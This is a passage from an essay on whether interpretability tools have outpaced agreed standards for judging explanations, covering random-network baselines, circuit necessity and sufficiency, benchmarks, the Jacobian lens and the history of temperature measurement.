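They also need an alternative hypothesis to test against. A simple one is that the result would have appeared in a random network too. Researchers apply the same method to B random copies of the network and calculate

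p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random copies does as well as the real network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The test need not take much compute, since 20 copies can bring p down to 1/21, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper tries this on BERT, using probes that predict whether a film review is positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. Without that comparison, many researchers would have taken the probes' accuracy as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. A random network still passes on which words are in a sentence, so a probe can learn that "terrible" suggests a negative review even if the network has learned nothing about the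 word. The sentiment probes therefore gave no clear evidence of what training had added, though BERT may still have information about sentiment.

The choice of random network matters. In another experiment, probes predicted where places are from the activations of a small Pythia model. The random copies kept the trained token vectors, to isolate what the later layers contribute. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they seem to preserve or build some geographic information beyond what the token vectors hold.

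Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. It shows that a result depends on training, but a false explanation could depend on training too. Méloux and colleagues found two incompatible algorithms in their XOR network, both with perfect scores, and both could have passed this test. The proposal also doesn't stop researchers from choosing questions that suit their favourite explanation, though readers can see the choice and object to it.

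Uncertainty also comes from how researchers run the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a preregistered study of circuits, reports a flip rate of 73% when researchers vary defensible choices. The metric is the most influential of these choices, but holding it constant lowers the rate by only 14 percentage points, so agreeing on a standard metric would solve only a small part of the problem. A circuit found with one reasonable set of choices may therefore reflect those choices as much as it reflects the network.

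Verbalisers usually give answers without a confidence estimate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to add one, using models that had learned a secret word but never wrote it. When an investigator can list the possible words, the best approach is to have the verbaliser score each of them. Otherwise, the investigator can ask 20 times and see how often the answers agree. This second method is an easy improvement because it needs only five known secret words to set up, but a verbaliser that relies on its own knowledge could give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

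### Five dimensions and a worked case

A single test is easier to pass by accident than several different ones. Barez and colleagues therefore propose that researchers assess every explanation on five dimensions and report all the results, including unfavourable ones.

| Dimension | What researchers check | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the parts rated as important really have large effects | Correlation between importance ratings and measured effects |
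| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts explain | Share of inputs on which changing those parts has a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Whether the findings survive changes that should not matter | Agreement between random seeds, or between paraphrases of a prompt |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Performance lost when researchers ablate the parts |
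| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Improvement in people's predictions of the model |

One good result isn't enough to show that an explanation is true. SAE units from Pythia models with random weights had accurate descriptions, but the accuracy of those descriptions was not evidence of a learned mechanism.

Two formulas are central to causal validity. If M is the model's average score on the behaviour, then

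necessity = 1 − M(circuit ablated) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(everything except the circuit ablated) / M(full model)

Suppose a model scores 0.90 on a task, and its score falls to 0.18 when researchers ablate a proposed circuit. The circuit's necessity is 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.80. When they instead ablate the same number of parts chosen at random, the score falls to 0.27, so the random set's necessity is 1 − 0.27/0.90 = 0.70. Most of the damage apparently comes from removing that many parts, whichever ones they are.

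The circuit still did slightly more damage, but a single random set can't show whether the difference is luck. Suppose the researchers try 100 random sets and 12 of them do at least as much damage as the circuit. The formula for p gives 13/101, or about 0.13, so they have little reason to single out the circuit. If none of the 100 does as much damage, p is about 0.01 and they have better reason to study the circuit further. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to compare circuits with random sets of the same size when testing for sufficiency as well as necessity.

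Necessity also depends on how well a model can do by guessing. On a yes-or-no task, a model that scores 0.90 might still score 0.50 after losing every relevant part. The circuit's necessity score would then be only about 0.44, however essential the circuit was. Necessity scores from different tasks are therefore hard to compare.

Backup parts can also let an incomplete explanation pass a test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a system in which parts A and B each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Ablating A changes nothing because B does the same job, so A has a necessity of 0. But A can produce the right output alone, so its sufficiency is 1. A researcher who looks only at sufficiency could accept either A or B as the whole circuit. If they accept B, they can find the mistake by setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The output changes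 to 1, which an explanation that mentions only B can't predict. The researcher knows which change to make in this example, but that is often hard to work out in a large network.

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. They admit that their metrics are not the only reasonable ones and that their thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis. Testing all five dimensions could be too expensive for large studies, especially because the last requires human participants. Results may also vary by task, since a method that works well for factual recall might do poorly for reasoning.

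The arbitrary thresholds are the most serious of these limits, because nobody can say in general whether a necessity of 0.80 is good enough. Comparing the circuit with random sets partly avoids this problem, because researchers only have to check whether the circuit scores higher than the random sets do. That can be enough to reject a circuit, but not to show that it is complete.

### What the benchmarks reward

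Benchmarks show which method does best on a shared set of tasks, which is more modest than showing that an explanation is true. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a network represents a causal variable.

According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), researchers submit circuits of several sizes, or a ranking of parts from which to build them, and the score combines faithfulness across all the sizes. This prevents a method from winning with one huge circuit that includes almost everything. To test a proposed causal variable, the organisers change its value and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

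The methods that did best at finding circuits either estimate each part's effect on the output or learn which parts can be removed without changing the behaviour. Distributed alignment search was best at finding causal variables, while SAE units were no better than ordinary neurons. But alignment search had one advantage, because it is trained on the variable it has to find, while an SAE is trained without any information about which variable will be tested. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how well SAEs help researchers who don't yet have a hypothesis.

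In the later shared task, methods with non-linear components did substantially better at finding causal variables. Their higher scores might reflect better methods or just more freedom to fit the hypothesis, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough non-linear map can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use. The organisers could help to separate the two effects by also running every entry on an untrained copy of each model and subtracting that score.

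*SAEBench* (2025) is a benchmark only for SAEs. It measures reconstruction accuracy, the quality of automated descriptions, the match between units and known concepts, feature absorption, and how well SAEs help with practical tasks such as unlearning and removing misleading correlations. This is broader than the reconstruction and sparsity scores researchers once relied on, but some of its tests are still easy to pass. On its test for matching units to concepts, the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues did almost as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues chose two SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, partly for their state-of-the-art results on SAEBench, but both recovered less than 10% of the true directions in the artificial data with common and rare features.

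*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* sets three standards for researchers' claims instead of scoring their tools. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if the same mechanism appears across runs and on unfamiliar inputs, and predictive if it specifies what will happen under untested conditions.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
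|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention-based explanations | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

One reason for the verdict on SAEs is that their units depend on the training data. In one case, researchers used chat conversations to identify a unit for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

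The paper's main example shows why reproducibility alone is not enough to confirm an explanation. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article, and one neuron is active whenever it does so. If every doctor in the training data is a man, and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either doctors or men. Both readings will pass any number of tests on similar data, because they differ only in what they predict for other inputs, such as a sentence about a female doctor. If the neuron represents doctors, the model is choosing the article's gender by profession, a bias worth correcting.

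The verdicts are broad judgements about whole families of methods, with no stated threshold for a "yes". Probes get the only clear "yes" for reproducibility, but the sentiment probes on random copies of BERT would also meet part of that standard, because they did better than guessing on copy after copy. Prediction is the hardest of the three standards to meet with a wrong explanation.

### When looking is better than measuring

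All these proposals aim for better measurements. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 essay from Anthropic's interpretability team, Olah and Jermyn worry that a young field can trust measurements too much. A summary statistic reduces rich data to one number and hides nearly everything else. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different on a graph.

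Olah and Jermyn complain that some papers define a metric and measure it carefully without showing that it tracks the property of interest. They include their own team's work in this criticism. A change to how the team trained its dictionaries of features looked promising in the summary statistics, but when the researchers inspected the features, they realised that the statistics were misleading.

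They also doubt that interpretability researchers know which hypotheses to test. A statistical test works well when scientists have a short list of plausible theories. But a physicist in the 1800s who tested every available explanation of the Sun's energy would have missed the right one, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics. Researchers who are still debating whether "feature" is a useful concept may also lack the ideas they need to form the right hypotheses.

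Olah and Jermyn want researchers to take detailed observations seriously as evidence. They look for a "signal of structure", meaning a pattern so complex that neither noise nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. One of their examples is the pattern of weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1. Such evidence can be valid even if it is cherry-picked. Robert Hooke's observation of cells through a microscope was good evidence regardless of how many uninteresting specimens he had looked at before.

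The control experiments support part of this argument. The SAE scores that did not distinguish trained from random networks were summary statistics. Heap and colleagues found a difference by looking at which kinds of token the units responded to, and they had expected that difference from earlier observations of individual units. A researcher who examined individual units might have noticed the problem sooner than one who compared only the averages.

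But saliency maps also look richly structured, and much of that structure comes from the image. Olah and Jermyn, who raise this example themselves, say researchers must consider every possible source of a pattern before crediting it to the network, and comparing it with a random network is one of the best ways to do so. It would be very surprising if random weights reproduced the pattern between curve detectors, but they evidently can produce SAE units with accurate descriptions.

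Qualitative research and statistical testing are more compatible than they seem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its rules because that work is meant to generate hypotheses. Olah and Jermyn accept that people can easily fool themselves with qualitative research, and they welcome numbers whose meaning researchers understand. Close observation is the better way to find phenomena worth explaining, but statistical tests are essential once a researcher claims to have explained one.

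A striking pattern can also be real while its explanation is wrong. Olah and Jermyn concede that people could argue about how to interpret the weights between the curve detectors. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars is a more worrying case, because nobody doubted its responses. Researchers cited it as evidence of superposition for years before Cammarata questioned that interpretation.

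## Have the tools developed faster than agreement on criteria?

People who say that interpretability's tools have outrun its standards are comparing how fast tools are developed with how fast researchers come to agree on what counts as a correct explanation. Tool development is easy to trace because developers announce each new tool, but hardly anyone has recorded how fast agreement forms.

### New tools since 2023

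SAEs became prominent in 2023, and Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were using them on models with billions of parameters. Other tools followed, several of them in 2026.

| Tool | Date | What it does | Evidence of success its developers offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 2023 | Rewrites an activation as a sum of a few units | Accurate rebuilding with few units, and units that people could interpret |
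| Transcoder | 2024 | Imitates an MLP, using few units to get from its input to its output | The same, applied to the MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 2025 | Lets each unit contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers | How often a model built from the units predicts the same next token |
| Activation oracle | By early 2026 | Answers questions about another model's activations | Correct answers about hidden facts, such as a secret word |
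| Natural language autoencoder | May 2026 | Describes an activation in words and rebuilds it from the description | Accurate rebuilding, and success in finding hidden goals |
| Jacobian lens (J-lens) | July 2026 | Lists the words a model is poised to say | The model could report the listed concepts, hold them in mind and reason with them |
| R-lens | 2026 | Changes the J-lens calculation so that errors build up less | Cleaner readings from early layers |
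| J++ lens | October 2026 | Leaves out activations that make the J-lens noisy | More reliable readings of the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning |

These measures have little in common. An SAE and a transcoder are similar enough to compare. But nobody could use the last column to choose between a natural language autoencoder and a J++ lens, although both are supposed to reveal what a model is "thinking".

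Older tools also stay in use. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) introduced another variant of the SAE in *Circuits Updates*. Researchers have more and more tools to compare.

One test that could cover many of them is to give a tool to an AI agent that investigates other models and see whether the agent does better. Natural language autoencoders have passed a test of this kind. According to Barez and colleagues, activation oracles can answer questions about activations correctly but gave such agents no clear advantage.

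### How the Jacobian lens acquired a theory

The J-lens is a good case for comparing the speed of a tool with the speed of its theory, because both are so recent. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An older tool from 2020, the logit lens, takes an activation from the middle of a model and converts it directly into scores for words, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The J-lens first estimates what those layers do on average. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the calculation as

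J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word probabilities = softmax(W N(J h))

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, and h_final is the activation after the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. J is a table of slopes showing how much each number in h_final changes when a number in h changes slightly. N rescales the result, W turns it into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

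Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (1, 2), where the first favours the word "cat" and the second favours "dog". The logit lens scores "cat" 1 and "dog" 2, so it puts "dog" first. But if the later layers usually triple the first number and halve the second, then J h = (3, 1) and the J-lens puts "cat" first. (This leaves out the rescaling.)

Because J is an average over many texts, the lens's reading reflects the model's general tendency to say a word. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study models' uncertainty, distinguishes this tendency from the activation's role in a particular prompt. If the later layers process a prompt in an unusual way, the lens's reading for that prompt can be wrong.

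In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote in August that the lens's principle and meaning still lacked a detailed theoretical discussion, which they went on to provide. They showed that J is the best linear approximation, for small changes, of what the later layers do, and interpreted the lens's reading as an average over the words the model expects to produce. They also used the theory to design a better version of the lens.

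Theory followed the tool within about a month. The theory explains what the lens calculates, but researchers also need to know whether the listed words are part of the model's reasoning. Yan and colleagues at Alibaba judged their version by whether it revealed the correct intermediate concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used much the same test for the J++ lens at Anthropic. They sorted activations into clusters, fitted a separate J to each, and learned a weight for each cluster, which mostly meant discarding the ones that gave poor readings.

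So two teams at different companies settled on a similar criterion within a few months. Its weakness is that experimenters have to know the intermediate concepts in advance. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the obvious intermediate concept is Texas. But a model that had memorised the answer might never use that concept, and if a lens displayed "Texas" anyway, the test would count this false reading as correct.

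### Six aims, and several meanings of "mechanistic"

Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the field lacks widely accepted evaluation standards. Their open questions include what it means to understand a network mechanistically, whether explanations have an objective ground truth, and which criteria should come first. They divide current research into six orientations, each with its own aim.

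| Orientation | Aim | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety measures that work without complete understanding | Performance on proxy tasks |
| Ambitious | A complete causal account of the model | Faithfulness, and whether explanations can stand in for the real parts |
| Developmental | An account of how abilities and mechanisms form during training | Signs of sudden changes that match the formation of a mechanism |
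| Across time | Prediction and control of future behaviour through training | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Agreement between a model's reports and its actual mechanisms |
| Automated | Analysis on a large scale with little human work | Coverage, robustness and faithfulness |

Most of these differences are harmless. A researcher who wants to forecast misbehaviour before training ends could succeed with a simple probe and has no reason to meet the standard for a complete causal account. The table is therefore good evidence that researchers have different aims but weak evidence that they disagree about criteria.

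The introspective orientation is an exception, because its success depends on solving a problem in another row. Nobody can check a model's report against its mechanisms without some way to identify them. Barez and colleagues suggest a partial test. If a model says that a feature led it to an answer, ablating that feature should make the answer less likely.

Learning theorists have noticed the missing definitions too. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is emerging, and they hope it will support interpretability as physics supports biology. They call mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" and note that its researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. They list defining the features that networks learn as one of ten open directions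 for research.

But Simon and colleagues also describe an informal picture that many interpretability researchers share, in which activations hold the values of variables, layers combine those variables in circuits, and the circuits carry out algorithms that people can understand to some degree. Researchers can collaborate on that basis without a formal definition. They are more likely to have trouble deciding whether a particular direction in the activations is a feature.

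The word "mechanistic" is itself ambiguous. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of it.

- In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
- In the broad technical sense, any description of a network's internals qualifies.
- In the narrow cultural sense, the word refers to work by a community that grew up around AI safety.
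- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, under which an explanation must trace the whole causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the account of induction heads would be incomplete by this standard, because it does not explain how the model detects that a text contains a repeating pattern. As of 2024, few people had adopted this definition.

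Their history suggests a different explanation for the lack of standards. In some cases, researchers had a standard before the new tools arrived, but many of the people who built the tools hadn't learned it. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of language models since at least 2016 and had their own workshop by 2018. They learned early that probes need proper baselines, because some probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. The mechanistic interpretability community began with image models and moved to language in 2021 without engaging much with this earlier work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it then reinvented methods and repeated old debates.

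### What counts of papers show

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) support the claim in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* with a survey of 617 papers on explaining machine learning models, all from three leading conferences. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. New methods were the main contribution of 77% of the papers, while 11% contained a formal definition of interpretability or explainability. In 56% of the papers, the researchers reported testing whether their explanations were faithful.

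These totals can't show which side is moving faster, but Moshkovitz and colleagues also give figures for two successive years of each conference, which can be checked for a trend.

| Share of papers that | NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | ICML, 2023 to 2024 | ICLR, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly propose a new method | 75% to 80% | 76% to 75% | 75% to 80% |
| Give a formal definition | 7% to 7% | 16% to 10% | 14% to 11% |
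| Propose a new evaluation metric | 19% to 16% | 13% to 15% | 16% to 24% |
| Test faithfulness | 49% to 52% | 58% to 53% | 63% to 61% |
| Are mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 18% to 23% | 8% to 17% | 20% to 30% |

The gap between methods and definitions was wide in both years, with little sign of growth. The apparent fall in definitions could easily be an error. When Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand, they agreed with 88% of them. If the model is wrong about 12% of the time, it could make as many errors as there are papers with a formal definition. The clearest trend is that the share of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose at all three conferences.

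Definitions and metrics are also imperfect signs of agreement, because researchers can agree without a formal definition, and a new metric may add to their disagreements. Interpretability researchers have proposed many criteria, including causal scrubbing, compact proofs and the five dimensions of Barez and colleagues, but they have been much slower to adopt the same ones.

Moshkovitz and colleagues give a better example of real disagreement, in which everyone has the same goal. Researchers have tested the faithfulness of saliency maps by randomizing the model, by altering the input, and by retraining the model without the highlighted parts. A map can pass one of these tests and fail another, so two people who both want a faithful map could reasonably disagree about whether a given map is faithful.

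Users face the same difficulty. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and almost a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct. However, only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability. Moshkovitz and colleagues also mainly criticize methods that claim to help people make decisions, and largely exempt research that studies a model's internals to advance science. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about explainable AI in general than about the tools in the first table.

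### The argument that the field already has a paradigm

Researchers often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution to a field. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey summarises how Kuhn thought paradigms change.

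1. Before a field has a paradigm, researchers share no theory or body of facts.
2. During normal science, they use the dominant paradigm to solve puzzles. Some results, called anomalies, resist explanation and accumulate.
3. In a crisis, researchers openly question basic assumptions and turn to philosophy.
4. In a paradigm shift, they gradually move to a new paradigm that handles the anomalies better.

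Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability was never at the first stage, because it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with neural networks. Many of its methods came from these fields, as did the idea that a network represents things, with representations spread over many neurons. In 1959 the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel looked for the stimuli that made a neuron respond, much as researchers now look for the texts that most activate a unit. Neuroscientists also burn or cool parts of the brain to see what changes, and ablation works on the same principle.

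Within this paradigm, Sharkey describes two smaller "waves". The first lasted from about 2012 to 2021 and ran into trouble over polysemantic neurons. The second began in 2022 with intensive work on superposition and soon adopted SAEs. By June 2025 Sharkey thought it was in crisis, because researchers had several anomalies they couldn't resolve:

- They had no satisfactory definition of a feature.
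- They couldn't say in general when a feature needs several dimensions, or where such a feature ends.
- They couldn't explain why features' directions are arranged as they are.
- SAE units split, absorbed each other, and changed with the size of the SAE.
- Nobody had a consistent account of a representation that spans several layers or attention heads.
- SAEs gave mixed results on practical tasks.

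Researchers did inherit shared standards, but these cover only part of what they need. Under one standard Sharkey cites, a researcher can contribute by showing that a neuron seems to represent something interesting, as neuroscientists did with a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston and AI researchers did with one that responded to Donald Trump. This standard helps researchers decide which findings deserve attention, but it doesn't help them choose between two explanations of the same neuron, such as the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars. Sharkey's argument therefore counts against the word "pre-paradigmatic" much more than against the claim that tools are ahead of criteria. The first anomaly on the list supports that claim, since researchers had spent years building tools to find features they couldn't define.

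Adam Shai replied that neuroscience may also lack the right framework. As weak evidence, Shai cited what he saw as limited progress from several years of applying neuroscience's approach to artificial networks, where experiments are easy. Shai also doubted that parameter decomposition, Sharkey's candidate for resolving the anomalies, differs much from earlier approaches. He rewrote part of Sharkey's argument for it as an argument for "activation decomposition", a made-up name for what most researchers were already doing. Shai thought the two arguments sound alike because researchers use words such as "feature" and "circuit" so loosely.

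Shai and Sharkey ended up disagreeing more about what to call the field than about its state. Shai suspected that people who call it pre-paradigmatic really mean that it lacks a good paradigm. Sharkey answered that parameter decomposition was not yet a new paradigm, or even a new wave, but would probably reduce the confusion about these words. Sharkey had already granted that the field could fairly be called pre-paradigmatic if people see it as a branch of machine learning, and wasn't sure that the label should affect what researchers do.

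### Tools that lag behind

Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They expect this gap to widen because models are improving faster than interpretability tools can scale. Training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours on graphics processors, and the largest models are far bigger.

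Changes in model design also cause problems. In a mixture-of-experts model, patching an activation can change which experts the model uses in later layers. Researchers then can't easily tell whether the output changed because of the information they inserted or because that information went to different experts.

None of this contradicts the claim about criteria, because tools can fall behind the models and still be ahead of researchers' agreement on how to judge those tools. The strictest tests in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* challenge the claim more directly. No existing technique passes them, so these criteria are ahead of the tools, but researchers haven't agreed to hold one another to them.

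### Signs that researchers are converging

Agreement has grown in some areas. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that when researchers in the mechanistic community interpret attention patterns, they back up their findings with causal tests more often than earlier researchers did. Benchmarks such as MIB and SAEBench let people compare some methods on the same tasks, and the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards practical tests.

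Research on one small problem shows how agreement can build up. Several teams studied networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. Barez and colleagues recount that one team proposed an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered an alternative. In 2025, a third team found both explanations incomplete and proposed a broader one that included them.

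Barez and colleagues use this example to warn that even careful explanations are provisional. It is also evidence of shared standards, because each team could point to something the previous account had left out, and the last account kept the correct parts of the earlier ones. These teams had the advantage of small networks and a task with well-understood mathematics, and teams that study commercial language models rarely have either.

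### How to measure agreement

There appears to be no published survey of what evidence interpretability researchers would accept for an explanation, let alone one repeated over several years. The closest studies don't measure this. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people in industry and academia. Ten took "interpretability" to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, and most of the 15 wanted common definitions. But people who agree on the meaning of the word could still disagree about whether a particular circuit explains a behaviour.

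*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) reports an audit of how openly ten well-known papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. An audit like this could show whether reporting improves over time, but ten papers are too few to establish a trend.

Kowalska (2025) describes recent work on mechanistic interpretability as accelerating. But some of the growth in papers that use the term may come from researchers relabelling their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers in natural language processing had financial and social reasons to adopt it.

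A survey about another disputed word offers a better model. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed 303 researchers about what they mean by "intelligence", their research goals, and which evaluations suit their notion of it. The researchers also estimated how widely others share that notion, so the survey could compare real disagreement with perceived disagreement. Interpretability researchers may overestimate or underestimate how much they disagree.

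For interpretability, it would be better to ask people to judge actual explanations than to choose between definitions. Researchers could read the same 20 explanations, each with its evidence and a stated purpose, and accept or reject each one. The organisers would then correct for chance:

agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two researchers chosen at random gave the same verdict 70% of the time, and guessing would produce a match 50% of the time, the agreement score would be (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A score of 1 would mean that everyone agreed, and 0 would mean that they agreed no more often than by guessing.

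The organisers would need to include people from both communities that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, and to repeat the exercise with comparable explanations in later years. ICLR publishes its peer reviews, so they could also check how often reviewers of the same interpretability paper disagreed about whether its evidence was sufficient, and whether this has changed since 2023. Finally, they would have to count the tools that researchers use, since a tool that nobody adopts doesn't need a shared criterion. If the number of tools in use had grown while agreement stayed flat or fell, the claim would be literally true.

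## What happened in other sciences whose instruments came before theory

Historians have traced how agreement formed in older sciences, though nobody has measured how quickly interpretability researchers are coming to agree. Physicists used thermometers for more than two centuries before they could define temperature without referring to a particular substance. Neuroscientists have powerful tools for recording and scanning brains but still argue about what the results explain.

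### Finding something that stays at one temperature

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang traces the history of temperature measurement. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker kept private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book). Makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. They tried melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a person could bear to keep a hand in.

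Boiling water was a less reliable fixed point for thermometers than it seemed. When the Royal Society in London set up a committee on the problem in 1776, even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point, according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Differences in air pressure explained part of this. The vessel also mattered, since the chemist Gay-Lussac later found that water boiled at 100.0°C in metal but at 101.2°C in glass. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, suspected that dissolved air also affected the boiling point, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively.

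Henry Cavendish, a member of the committee, recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, which worked well. In 1842 François Marcet heated water to more than 105°C and found that the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100°C. Around 1880, however, John Aitken showed that steam can cool below its usual condensing point if the air contains no dust. Nobody had known to check for dust, but the standard had been reliable for a century because ordinary air contains it.

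### The circle

With two fixed points, a maker can mark 0 and 100 on the glass and divide the space between them evenly. Different liquids expand in different ways, though, so thermometers that agree at both ends can disagree in the middle. NYU's notes give these readings for three thermometers in the same conditions:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
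| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To say which is right, an experimenter has to know how the height of the liquid, Y, depends on the temperature, T:

T = f(Y)

Trusting the mercury thermometer means assuming that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. An experimenter can't check this by plotting the mercury's height against the true temperature, because finding the true temperature requires a thermometer that already measures it correctly.

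De Luc tried to escape by mixing hot and cold water. If m₁ and m₂ are the amounts of water and T₁ and T₂ their temperatures, the mixture should have the temperature

T = (m₁T₁ + m₂T₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Mixing equal amounts of water at 0°C and 100°C should therefore give water at 50°C. De Luc used a scale on which water freezes at 0 degrees and boils at 80, so the halfway point was 40. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, his thermometers read 38.6 with mercury, 33.7 with alcohol and 19.2 with water. Mercury was the best of the three by this test.

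The formula holds only if water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature. Suppose it needed 10% more heat per degree above 50°C than below. The hot half would then release more heat as it cooled, and the mixture would settle at about 52.3°C. John Dalton raised this objection in 1808. He thought De Luc's mixtures were hotter than calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied they were colder, and settling the matter would have required a trustworthy thermometer.

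### Regnault's more modest test

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault stopped trying to prove that any thermometer was right and instead tested whether thermometers of one kind agreed with each other when he changed something that shouldn't matter. This test requires almost no theory of heat. An oven can't have two temperatures at once, so if two mercury thermometers in it disagree, at least one is wrong.

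Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150°C | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 200°C | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250°C | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300°C | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350°C | 360.50 | 354.00 |

By 350°C the two mercury thermometers were 6.5 degrees apart. Air thermometers that Regnault filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other, and he decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

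This was a good reason to drop mercury at high temperatures, but it didn't prove that air thermometers were correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that measurements can also agree because they share a bias. A thermometer containing a different gas disagreed with Regnault's air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320°C. Regnault was also lucky to get a clear result, since several kinds of thermometer might have passed his test while disagreeing with one another, or every kind might have failed.

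Regnault's own apparatus contained mercury thermometers, even though he had discredited them. He used them to correct for the small amount of air in some thin tubes, where an error of a degree or two hardly mattered. He judged the apparatus by whether its final readings agreed.

### Kelvin's scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any substance. He defined it with a perfect heat engine, an imaginary machine that takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. Thomson's first version dates from 1848. In 1854, after James Joule had persuaded him that heat and work can turn into each other, he adopted a second:

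T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Here Q₁ is the heat the engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it releases at T₂. If it takes in 400 units and releases 300, the ratio of T₁ to T₂ is 4 to 3, whatever the engine contains.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson had to connect his definition to a real thermometer. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would match his scale exactly, but ideal gases don't exist either. Joule and Thomson forced real gases through a narrow opening and measured the slight cooling. An ideal gas would have stayed at the same temperature, so they could use the cooling to estimate how far real gases differ from ideal ones. The corrections were tiny; according to NYU's notes, an air thermometer was off by about 0.4 degrees at 300°C.

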